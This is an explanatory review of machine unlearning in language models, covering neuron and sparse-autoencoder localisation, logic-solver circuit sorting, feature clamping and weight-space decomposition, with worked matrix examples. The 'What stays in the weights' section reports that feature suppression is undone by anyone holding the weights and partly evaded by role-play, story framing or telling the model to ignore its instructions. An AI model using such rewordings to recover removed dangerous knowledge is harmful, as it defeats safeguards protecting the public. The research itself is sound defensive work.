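# Parameter decomposition for separating mechanisms that share neurons

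## Unlearning, neurons and weights

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model. For example, a company may want to remove a private person's phone number or the steps for building a weapon from its language model while keeping everything else. Retraining a large model without that data is far too expensive, so researchers look for ways to change the existing one.

Parameter decomposition is a possible way to remove unwanted knowledge from a neural network, though it was first proposed as a way to understand networks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed a version that splits the numbers that make up a trained network into a sum of simpler parts, so that any one input needs only a few of them. If one part held the unwanted knowledge and nothing else, deleting it would remove that knowledge and leave the rest alone.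 How likely it is that such a part exists depends on how networks store what they learn.

### What unlearning has to achieve

Two sets of examples define an unlearning task. The forget set contains examples of the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) gives four criteria for success. First, the model's output on forget prompts must move well away from the old answer. Second, the same must hold for rewordings of those prompts that the unlearning method never saw. Third, the output on retain prompts must stay close to what it was. Fourth, unlearning must take less computation than retraining.

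The facts to be forgotten are finite, but each can be elicited in many ways. The model should retain everything else it can do, which nobody can list. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a test around this difference in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. One of their forget topics is the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which the space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. They ask for such facts directly, in reverse (which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds?), and without naming the shuttle. To test what the model retains, they ask when Challenger first flew and how deep the Challenger Deep is.

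Their results on a small Llama model show both kinds of failure. RMU, a well-known method, pushes the model's internal activations on forget examples in a random direction. After RMU, direct questions brought out only 4% of the forget facts, but at least one other type of question brought out all of them. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle's other history. After four of the six methods, including RMU, it answered none correctly. Training examples that marked the boundary between the two sets more finely greatly improved every method except RMU.

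Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for a stricter result, in which the changed model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained on all the original data except the forget set. A model that has only learned to refuse does not meet this standard. Some well-known language-model benchmarks score only outputs and have no retrained model for comparison, so a refusal can count as removal.

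### Weights, neurons and the residual stream

At each step, a neural network multiplies a list of numbers, the activation vector, by a weight matrix, which is a grid of numbers set during training. Each number in the result is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector. Between these multiplications, the network applies a simple nonlinear function to each number. A common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

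A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's hidden activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically uses the word only where part of the architecture, such as a ReLU, makes the coordinates special. Elsewhere, one could transform the activations and undo the transformation in the next matrix, and the model would behave identically with different coordinates.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one activation vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, and this vector, the residual stream, runs through the whole network. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own output back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything that earlier layers have written, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out. Attention layers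 carry information from one token's position to another. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") work on each position separately, and they compute

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the residual stream, σ is the nonlinear function and b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. W₁ typically maps the stream to a much longer vector, whose coordinates are the layer's neurons, and W₂ maps that back to the stream.

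These layers are an obvious place to look for stored knowledge. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out that they hold two thirds of a transformer's parameters, and found that they work rather like a lookup table. Each neuron has a row of W₁, which is the pattern it matches, and a column of W₂, which is what it adds to the stream when the pattern appears. Without the offsets, the layer's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation; *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives the formula. Deleting a neuron means deleting its row and column, so unlearning would be easy if each neuron held one piece of knowledge.

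### Reading along V, writing along U

A rank-one matrix is the simplest kind of weight matrix that does anything. It is the product UVᵀ of two vectors, and its effect on an input x is

UVᵀx = (V · x) U

The matrix measures how much of x lies along V, the read vector, and outputs that amount of U, the write vector. The output is therefore always a multiple of U, and it is zero when x is at right angles to V.

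Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and apart from the simplest cases there are infinitely many such sums, which don't all mean the same thing. Take the two-by-two matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and suppose that its two outputs are neurons. One way to split it is by neuron:

- one piece reads along (1, 1) and writes to the first neuron only
- the other reads along (1, −1) and writes to the second neuron only

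Another way is to split it by input:

- one piece reads along (1, 0) and writes (1, 1), so it touches both neurons
- the other reads along (0, 1) and writes (1, −1), which also touches both

Both pairs add up to the same matrix, so the weights alone give no reason to prefer either, but the inputs can. If the inputs for one body of knowledge are always multiples of (1, 0) and those for another are always multiples of (0, 1), then each example needs only one piece of the split by input but both pieces of the split by neuron.

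### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

Networks seem to learn something like this arrangement on their own. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents something, such as "this text is in French", and the activation vector is roughly a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of d dimensions can contain at most d directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network represents more than d features by using directions that overlap.

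Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a very small network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

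*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. It places red at (1, 0), green at (−½, √3/2) and blue at (−½, −√3/2), so the three directions are 120 degrees apart. If only green is present, reading along the red direction gives −½ instead of zero. This error is called interference, and a ReLU removes it here because it is negative. But a mixture of all three colours can land on the same point as a different colour. A dark red (one third red only) and a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) both land on (⅓, 0), so no later computation can distinguish them. This doesn't happen with at most two colours at a time, so superposition works as long as few features are active at once.

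In this example, the first coordinate changes with red, green and blue. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and if there are more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. Features that seldom occur together interfere little when they overlap, so the features that share a neuron need not be related. For example, a neuron that helps to recall a shuttle accident may also help with French grammar.

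Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of two features at right angles to each other, both turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons are then polysemantic, although the features don't overlap. The two-by-two matrix above is a case of this. Barez and colleagues also stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons, though there is plenty of evidence for them, can have other causes. The cause matters less for unlearning, since deleting a polysemantic neuron damages everything that uses it either way.

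The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its entry in z. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, and the constant λ sets how heavily they count. The learned directions are candidate features, and many of them are much easier to interpret than single neurons. But a sparse autoencoder splits up activations. The weights that produce those activations stay in one piece.

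### Ablation and KL divergence

Ablating part of a network means scaling it down, partly or to zero, and observing what changes. The part can be a neuron, a feature or a piece of a weight matrix. If ablating it removes a behaviour, the part was necessary for that behaviour.

A language model's output is a set of probabilities for the next token, so "what changes" needs a measure of distance between two such sets. The common choice is the KL divergence:

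KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

Here P is the original model's probabilities, Q is the ablated model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the ablated model gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Swapping P and Q would give about 0.51, so the order matters.

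A good removal should keep this number near zero on the retain set and raise it well above zero on the forget set. A high value on the forget set is only weak evidence of a good removal, though, because a model that produces gibberish after the removal would also score high.

### Three ways to share a network

The forget mechanism is the computation in the weights that produces the model's behaviour on the forget set, and the retain mechanism is the one that produces its behaviour on the retain set. How hard it is to remove only the forget mechanism depends on what the two have in common.

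If the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep sit in separate neurons, the only difficulty is finding the right neurons to delete. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this separation, but one can train for something close to it. Boglioni and colleagues taught language models the personal details of invented people in six groups, three to forget and three to retain. They let each group's examples update only its own 5% of the weights they had set aside for this, with no overlap. But they assigned the weights individually and at random, so a single neuron will usually have weights from several groups.

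Two mechanisms may also be distinct and still use the same neurons. Braun and colleagues built a toy network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs that has to compute x + ReLU(x) for each input x. With one neuron per function, it could compute only half of them. The trained network does better by spreading each function over several neurons that also serve other functions, so ablating one neuron harms several unrelated functions. The two-by-two matrix behaves the same way. Ablating its first neuron changes the response to both inputs, while subtracting the piece that responds to inputs along (1, 0) removes the response to the first input and leaves the response to the second unchanged. In a full network, a nonlinear function comes next and mixes the two signals, so removing one piece leaves the other mechanism unharmed only under certain conditions. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms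 From Neural Networks* (2026) considers the possibility that distinct mechanisms in a transformer also share a weight matrix while responding to different parts of activation space.

Finally, both sets may use the same mechanism. Whatever lets a model recognise the name "Challenger" presumably helps it answer both the question about the accident and the one about the first flight. Yoon and colleagues raise the harder question of whether a model that must forget how to make bombs should also lose the general chemistry that bears on it. Where a single computation does the same job for both sets, no way of splitting the weights will help, and someone has to decide which set matters more.

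Some kind of sharing seems to make unlearning more destructive, as Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) found in a controlled experiment in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. But looking at which neurons are active won't reveal the kind of sharing, because a neuron that is active on both the forget set and the retain set may carry one mechanism or two. Braun and colleagues argue that the weights can distinguish these cases. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in a single mechanism, spread over many neurons and several layers. On their view, one vector in the space of all the network's weights should implement this fact, and ablating it should change nothing on inputs that do not use the fact. If they are right, two mechanisms in the same neurons would be two different vectors, and one could be removed without the other. Can such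 vectors be found in a trained network and used to separate the two mechanisms?

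## How far neuron-level and feature-level localisation get

Most attempts at precise unlearning begin with localisation, the search for the part of a network responsible for the forget set. That part may be a neuron, a layer or a feature. Researchers then delete it, retrain it or suppress it while the model runs. These methods are older and more tested than parameter decomposition, and some work well by their own measures. When they fall short, it is usually because the part they find is also used for the retain set.

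### Deleting single neurons

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested whether switching off a few neurons can remove one memorised text. They collected passages that language models can recite almost word for word. They used five localisation methods to pick the neurons that seemed responsible for each passage, then switched those neurons off. With the method that best erased the target passage, switching off 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B made the model lose 57.7% of the passage's tokens on average. But with all five methods, switching off the chosen neurons also tended to damage recall of other memorised passages, because some of them relied on the same neurons.

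The methods may have picked the wrong neurons. This is hard to check because nobody knows where a trained model stores a given passage, and, as Boglioni and colleagues point out, agreement between two localisation methods doesn't show that either is right. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model on a sentence it had never seen and letting only a few randomly chosen columns of W₂ change (each neuron has one column), so they knew which neurons had changed. The five methods ranked in the same order on this test as on the deletion test.

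*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether existing localisation methods help with unlearning. The test used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, with a tenth of it as the forget set. Three localisation methods each chose 10% of the columns of W₂, and unlearning could change only those. On a scale that rewards both forgetting and retention, the three methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525 on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while columns picked at random scored 0.529. On a second model, OLMo, random columns scored 0.582 and the best method scored 0.542. One of the three methods, WAGLE, normally scores individual weights, so the switch to whole columns may have put it at a disadvantage.

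Lee and colleagues then tested localisation under the most favourable conditions, where the correct columns were known. They trained a model on the retain set only, picked 10% of the columns at random, and taught the model the forget set by changing only those columns. Then they unlearned the forget set twice, once by changing the true columns and once by changing an equal number of other columns. Across four unlearning methods and two models, knowing the true columns made no statistically significant difference.

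This result concerns retraining and may not carry over to deletion, because training can make other columns cancel the old knowledge while leaving the columns that hold it unchanged. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) gives some reason to think this happens in practice. It studies "concept vectors", weight vectors that encode concrete concepts, in two open models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them as the model ran. Ablating the vectors directly removed the knowledge and made the models less susceptible to adversarial prompts.

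In the experiment with planted knowledge, the model already used the chosen columns for the retain set, so instead of deleting whole neurons, one should subtract only the change that training on the forget set made to those columns. That change is a vector in weight space, and subtracting it would restore the retain-only model exactly. For an ordinary model, nobody has a record of such a change, so someone would have to find it another way.

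### Sorting units with a logic solver

*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the parts of a language model into those that matter for the forget set, those that matter for the retain set, and those in conflict because they matter for both. It calls these parts "neurons", but they are much larger than single coordinates. Each is a whole MLP layer, or one of the query, key and value matrices that control what an attention head reads and passes on.

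Chen and colleagues first represent the model as a graph, with an arrow from each unit to every unit that uses its output. They search this graph for a circuit, a small part that roughly reproduces the model's output on a given set of examples. They do this once for the forget set and once for the retain set.

Chen and colleagues also work out how the units in each circuit combine. Two units form an AND gate if the next unit works only when both are intact, and an OR gate if one is enough. To tell these apart, they corrupt connections in a working model and restore connections in a corrupted one. Corrupting one input breaks an AND gate, and restoring one revives an OR gate. Where the contributions add up, they assume the stricter case, in which every contributor must change to break the forget circuit and every contributor must stay unchanged to preserve the retain circuit.

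The next step turns the circuits into logic. Each unit becomes a variable, with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "change". The gates of the two circuits give two formulas, Φ_f and Φ_r, and the goal is to satisfy

Φ = Φ_f ∧ Φ_r ∧ ¬output_f ∧ output_r

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". In words, the forget circuit must fail while the retain circuit keeps working.

A solver then searches for values that satisfy Φ. If the forget circuit needs both A and B, but either one is enough for the retain circuit, the solver can change B and keep A, which makes B a forget unit and A a retain unit (the reverse also works). If instead either A or B is enough for the forget circuit, and the retain circuit needs both B and C, breaking the forget circuit requires changing both A and B. But the retain circuit needs B to stay, so no assignment works and B is a conflict unit.

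The forget set in one of their experiments was the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a collection of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Chen and colleagues paired it with four retain sets, each a single narrow task:

| Retain set | Forget units | Conflict units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 15.7% | 32.3% |
| SST-2 (whether a text is positive or negative) | 3.7% | 44.2% |
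| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 5.0% | 43.1% |
| Bool (evaluating logical expressions) | 3.9% | 44.1% |

Conflict units outnumber forget units two to one when the retain task is Winogrande and almost twelve to one when it is SST-2. As Chen and colleagues added more tasks to the retain set, the model forgot less, which they attribute to a growing number of conflicts. A realistic retain set would cover everything else the model can do, so presumably even fewer units would be free of conflict.

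After labelling the units, Chen and colleagues retrain the forget units to give answers such as "I don't know". They then retrain the conflict units to forget the forget set and preserve performance on the retain set at the same time. This works well by the usual measures of localised unlearning. Compared with WAGLE, CLUE forgot more in 11 of 12 pairings of a forget set with a retain set, and did better on the retain set in all 12. With SST-2 as the retain set, CLUE lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 55.5% to 26.7%, and WAGLE lowered it to 29.2%, where guessing gives 25%. CLUE also changed fewer of the model's parameters, 58% against 90% for WAGLE. The labels seem informative, because retraining all the weights in the second stage, rather than only the conflict units, lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 26 points.

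The model also lost much that neither set covered. Its average accuracy on unrelated tasks fell from 62.4% to 38.8%, barely above the 38.4% after WAGLE. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, it scored 23.9%, no better than guessing. But its accuracy on SST-2 rose from 72.7% to 91%. Retraining evidently taught the model this task as well, so a high score on the retain set is poor evidence that the original abilities survived.

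The labels are too coarse to separate mechanisms that share neurons. Nearly all MLP layers were labelled as wholly or partly in conflict, and such a layer, like a shared neuron, may carry one mechanism or two. After unlearning with SST-2 as the retain set, the share of conflict units fell from 44.2% to 28.0%. Some of the overlap may therefore have been avoidable, though the forget circuit may do a different job in the retrained model, such as refusing.

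### Training models with less sharing

CLUE measures overlap in existing models, so it can't establish how much harm the overlap causes. Wybitul and colleagues varied the overlap. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set (3.7% of the tokens), and used selective gradient masking to keep biology separate from the rest.

In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. When the training text was a biology article, only the reserved weights could change. For a random tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. They trained the whole network as usual on the remaining articles. The six models used this procedure for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their training. As that share increased, the activations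 for biology texts moved further from those for other texts, mostly between the 40% and 60% models.

Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without using any information about the reserved weights. They compared the harm to the retain set at equal forgetting, defined as a fixed rise in loss on biology. With a form of gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set, the harm was about 4 times smaller in the most disentangled models than in the ordinary one. With RMU the ratio was also about 4, but RMU did so little harm to any of the models that the absolute difference is small. With the third method, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values, the ratio was only 1.3 and the error bars overlap.

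This is good evidence that sharing is one cause of collateral damage, since the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout. It is weaker evidence about what kind of sharing matters. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate entanglement, because masking may also have changed other properties of the models. They measured entanglement from final-layer activations averaged over each text, so two domains can look far apart on this measure and still share neurons or weights in earlier layers. The method also must be applied during training, so it cannot remove knowledge from a model that is already trained.

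Sharing may also depend on how facts are connected in the training text. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) scored questions about Harry Potter and US senators by how well connected the names in them are, treating names as connected if they appear together in the source texts. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changes on the retain set, they recalled the best-connected facts least often. Shah and colleagues suspect that these facts share parameters with many others in the forget set, so unlearning changes those parameters repeatedly, but they did not examine the parameters.

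### Choosing which features to suppress

Sparse autoencoder features are much finer units than those CLUE uses, so a natural approach is to find the features associated with the forget set and reduce their activations.

The simplest way to find the features related to a topic is to count how often each feature fires on texts about it. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, ran Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, on texts about dangerous biology and texts about harmless biology, and recorded how often each feature fired on each kind. They discarded every feature that fired on more than a tiny fraction of the harmless tokens (0.01%, for example) and kept the few that fired most often on the texts about dangerous biology.

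Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, also take into account how strongly a feature fires. For feature j with activation f_j, they compute the ratio

r_j = mean of f_j² on the forget set / mean of f_j² on the retain set

They keep the features with the highest ratios, typically the top 5%, and from these take the 10 to 20 that are strongest on the forget set. They justify using squares by showing that if the output responds linearly to a feature, with the same sensitivity on every input, then setting the feature to zero changes the output by a KL divergence proportional to the mean of f_j². Real networks satisfy this condition only roughly, but at equal strength, accuracy on the forget questions was 8% lower with features selected this way than with features selected by counting. Any such selection also depends on the autoencoder, since a wider one may divide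 one feature into several narrower ones (feature splitting).

Once the features are known, one can clamp them by overwriting their activations with a fixed number. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found that setting features to zero did not remove enough, so they used a negative number wherever a chosen feature fired. This deletes the feature and also adds the opposite of its direction to the residual stream, which can produce activations unlike any that the later layers received in training.

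Crude interventions on features can badly damage a model's other abilities. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma-2-2b-it with a single feature that stands for cyber threats, using a fixed negative strength. Accuracy dropped from 37.6% to 29.9% on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, but also from 56.8% to 35.8% on MMLU and from 43.8% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a higher strength, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell to 27.1%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 25.1%, the level of guessing. Gentler settings can leave too much of the target knowledge in place. In the tests by Muhamed and colleagues, fixed clamping that preserved 99% of the model's MMLU accuracy left it able to answer 59% of the questions it was meant to forget.

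### Suppressing features only on some inputs

Much of this harm comes from features that activate weakly or by accident on harmless text. Khoriaty and colleagues noticed that an autoencoder's features are seldom exactly zero, so a rule that clamps a feature whenever its activation is above zero triggers far too often. They raised the threshold slightly. In a second version, they left the forget features unchanged and used them only as a trigger. If any of them rises above the threshold, the method clamps one other feature associated with refusals.

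On the biology questions in WMDP, the second version reduced accuracy from 58.6% to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% for RMU. It also reduced accuracy on a selection of MMLU subjects from 57.1% to 53.5%, while RMU did not lower it. Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two results into one score, which is 0.82 for their method and 0.81 for RMU. They acknowledge that the comparison slightly favours their method, because they selected features using harmless biology texts, while RMU's retain set was general Wikipedia text.

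Muhamed and colleagues decide once per text, rather than at each token, whether to clamp a chosen set of features. They compute the share of tokens on which at least one of these features fires. If this share is higher than on 95% of the texts in the retain set, they clamp all the chosen features at every token. Otherwise they leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

Muhamed and colleagues used only biology questions that the original model had answered correctly with the options in every possible order, so the starting accuracy was 100%. Their method reduced it to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for fixed clamping. On MMLU questions selected in the same way, accuracy was still 99.3%. The method also worked without a forget set, when they chose features by searching the features' written descriptions for "Biology".

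The MMLU questions in that test came from history, geography, computer science and human aging, so a method that suppressed nearly all biology, harmless or not, could still score well on them. A harder comparison used the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and a fan encyclopedia about the same characters as the retain set. The score for knowledge of the novels fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score for the encyclopedia rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. RMU hardly changed either score. The model could still recite a fair amount of the novels, though its score for verbatim memory fell from 15.8 to 8.7.

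This approach separates the forget set from the retain set largely by sorting inputs. Once the trigger fires, the intervention affects every token, including harmless ones in the same text. Because the trigger depends on a share of tokens, a short dangerous question inside a long harmless document could stay below the threshold. This may be acceptable for a company that wants to block a topic behind its own interface. The approach doesn't require the network to have separate mechanisms for the two sets, and it provides little evidence that the network has them.

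### Teaching an autoencoder what to look for

It is fairly easy to find features for a topic as broad as biology. A request to forget one person is harder, and Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, argue that ordinary autoencoders are badly suited to it. An autoencoder learns by rebuilding activations, so it gains most from whatever makes up most of them. Suppose that an activation vector is a sum of independent parts, that part j has energy E_j (its average squared length), and that the autoencoder captures a fraction C_j of that energy. The reconstruction error is then

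Σ E_j (1 − C_j)

In a Qwen model, Zehavi and colleagues compared the energy in the three main directions of the background text with the energy in the three main directions left in the forget examples after removing the background. The background had about 329 times as much energy, so capturing an extra 0.3% of the background lowers the error as much as capturing everything specific to the forget set.

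The proposed remedy, SCALPEL, changes the autoencoder's training objective. For each author in the TOFU forget set, it creates many versions of the same facts, such as paraphrases, short biographies and translations into another language and back. An added term rewards the autoencoder for giving similar features to all versions that concern the same author, and different features to texts from the retain set. SCALPEL also reserves one block of features for what all texts have in common and another for what is specific to the targets, and intervenes only on the second block.

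To measure the effect, Zehavi and colleagues divide a feature's average activation on one author by its average on the background. For the five best features per author, this ratio averaged 1.9 in an ordinary autoencoder, 4.0 with the additional objective, and 24.5 with the separate blocks as well. Unlearning improved accordingly. Suppressing an ordinary autoencoder's features considerably reduced the model's general ability, while SCALPEL was competitive with RMU and with gradient-based retraining. TOFU is a demanding test because its forget and retain authors come from the same generator and differ in little except their facts. However, the experiments covered only three small models and only invented people.

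### What stays in the weights

SCALPEL and the clamping methods have in common that they act on activations while the model runs. SCALPEL, for instance, replaces the residual stream h at one layer with

h′ = h − α Σ z_j(h) d_j

where the sum runs over the chosen features, z_j(h) is the activation of feature j, d_j is its direction, and α sets the strength. Every weight matrix before and after this step is the same as it was. The earlier layers still write the forbidden knowledge into the stream, and the later layers can still read it.

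Anyone who has the weights can leave out the extra step and get the original model back. Khoriaty and colleagues call this trivial and conclude that the model's weights must stay closed. Zehavi and colleagues likewise write that SCALPEL does not erase the trace in the parameters. Even without access to the weights, a user may get around the intervention. Wang and colleagues steered a feature, which lowered the model's accuracy on cybersecurity questions to 29.9%. Accuracy rose to between 33% and 42% when they reworded the questions as hypothetical scenarios, role play or stories, or told the model to ignore its instructions.

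Wang and colleagues therefore use features to guide a change to the weights. They find the feature directions most and least relevant to the forget set. They then train the model to move its activations on forget examples toward the least relevant directions, and penalise weight changes that lie outside the most relevant ones. This reduced accuracy on the cybersecurity questions to 23.9%, and accuracy stayed at or below 25% when they reworded the questions. MMLU fell by only about one point and GSM8K by less than two. These results are strong, but the method still retrains the model and scrambles its activations much as RMU does, so it may cancel the forget mechanism without removing it.

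It is also possible to build a feature's removal directly into the weights. If d is the feature's direction, with length 1, one can replace each later matrix W that reads the stream with

W − (Wd)dᵀ

This subtracts a rank-one piece that reads along d, so the new matrix gives no output for input in that direction. In superposition, this also affects other features. Take red at (1, 0), green at (−½, √3/2) and blue at (−½, −√3/2) again. Removing the red direction sets the first coordinate to zero. Green on its own keeps three quarters of its strength, but green and blue together add up to (0, 0), so the network can't distinguish them from no colour at all. A different read vector won't help, because green and blue span the plane, so any vector that reads red also reads at least one of them. A sparse autoencoder avoids some of this damage because its encoder is nonlinear and can leave the red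 feature at zero when only green and blue are present. But that encoder is a separate network, and changing W alone can't reproduce what it does.

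## When part of the weights can be removed without harm to the rest

Whether subtracting a piece of a weight matrix harms performance on the retain set depends on how much the retain activations overlap with the piece's read vector and on what the later layers do with the resulting change in the matrix's output. A two-by-two matrix is enough to show both effects.

### Two mechanisms in two neurons

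Let W have the rows (3, −1) and (3, 1), and suppose that its two outputs are neurons. W is the sum of two rank-one terms:

- the forget term reads along (1, 1) and writes (1, 2), so its rows are (1, 1) and (2, 2)
- the retain term reads along (1, −1) and writes (2, 1), so its rows are (2, −2) and (1, −1)

For the forget input (0.5, 0.5), the forget term computes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and outputs (1, 2), while the retain term computes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and outputs nothing. For the retain input (0.5, −0.5), the forget term computes 0 and the retain term computes 1, so the output is (2, 1). Both neurons are active on both inputs.

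| What is removed | Output on the forget input | Output on the retain input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| First neuron | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Second neuron | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Forget term | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

Zeroing either neuron damages both outputs without fully removing either. Subtracting the forget term completely removes the forget output and leaves the other unchanged.

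The same calculation works for any matrix and any rank-one term:

(W − UVᵀ)x = Wx − (V · x)U

So removing the term changes the output on x by (V · x)U. If a retain input is at right angles to V, the output stays exactly the same, however many neurons the two mechanisms share. This is true even when the write vectors overlap, as (1, 2) and (2, 1) do here, with a cosine similarity of 0.8.

The same rule applies to deleting a neuron. The first neuron is the term that reads along (3, −1) and writes (1, 0). It reads 1 from the forget input and 2 from the retain input, so deleting it changes the output more on the retain input, where the output should stay the same, than on the forget input.

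### When the read vectors overlap

Real retain inputs are unlikely to be exactly at right angles to V. For example, the input (0.65, −0.35) is the old retain input plus 30% of the forget input. Its dot product with V is 0.3, so removing the forget term lowers the output from (2.3, 1.6) to (2, 1).

This may or may not matter, depending on what comes next. Call the two outputs y₁ and y₂, and consider three possible neurons in the next layer:

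- ReLU(2y₁ − y₂) gives 3 before and after, because (2, −1) is at right angles to the write vector (1, 2)
- ReLU(y₂ − 2) gives 0 before and after, because the neuron was off anyway
- ReLU(y₂ − 1.2) gives 0.4 before and 0 after, so the removal turns the neuron off

Guarantees are difficult in the third case because a small change in the weights can change which neurons are active. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this problem in a proof about small networks by adding a correction to each neuron's weights that restores the original pattern of activity. The correction works because the proof assumes that the training examples are nearly at right angles to one another.

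The nonlinearity can also make a removal harmless. In the earlier colour example, removing the red direction from everything that reads the stream made an equal mix of green and blue look like no colour. Suppose instead that the next matrix has one output neuron per colour, each reading along its own colour's direction, with a ReLU after it. The term for red reads along (1, 0) and writes only to the red neuron. It reads −½ from green, so its read vector overlaps with a retain input, but the red neuron outputs zero for green with or without the term. Removing this term therefore deletes red and leaves green, blue and their mixture intact.

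For small changes, one formula covers both the reading and what happens later. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, which says how sensitive the loss is to each direction of that output. Subtracting a small fraction ε of the term changes the loss on input x by roughly

−ε (δ · U)(V · x)

If either factor is zero, the change does no harm to first order. This is a special case of a result by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*. They show that, to first order, a change to the weights leaves the loss on every retain example unchanged if and only if it is at right angles to the gradients of all those losses, with angles measured in a way that depends on the optimiser. But removing a whole term is not a small change, and a ReLU can switch on or off during the removal, as the third neuron shows.

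### From one matrix to a whole network

Under a stricter condition, a whole network's output can be preserved exactly. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that receives successive unlearning requests, where later requests should not disturb earlier ones. It proves that the model's output on a protected example stays the same, however large the weight changes are, if the change to each weight matrix gives zero when multiplied by every activation vector that the matrix receives from that example. The first changed layer then produces the same output as before, so the next layer receives the same input, and so on through the last layer.

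Belieni and colleagues protect earlier forget sets, but the argument applies equally to a retain set. For a rank-one term, the condition requires V · x = 0 at every token. The edit must also leave biases, embeddings and normalisation parameters unchanged. In practice, they meet the condition only approximately. They store a compressed summary of the protected activations, which misses some directions, and rewordings of a protected example can produce activations that the summary doesn't cover.

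A large retain set may leave no exactly safe direction. With (0.5, −0.5) as the only retain input, (1, 1) is safe. Adding (0.65, −0.35) leaves no safe direction, because the two inputs span the plane. One can still look for the direction that the retain activations use least, measured by summing the squares of the retain inputs' components along each direction of length 1. The smallest possible sum is 0 with the first input alone and about 0.022 with both, compared with 1.023 for the most heavily used direction with both.

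Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, do this for language models. They collect the retain activations at a layer as the columns of a matrix H, and allow an edit E to read only along directions whose total is below a threshold γ. The harm then has a limit:

‖E H‖ ≤ √γ ‖E‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A lower γ protects the retain set better but leaves fewer directions in which to change anything on the forget set.

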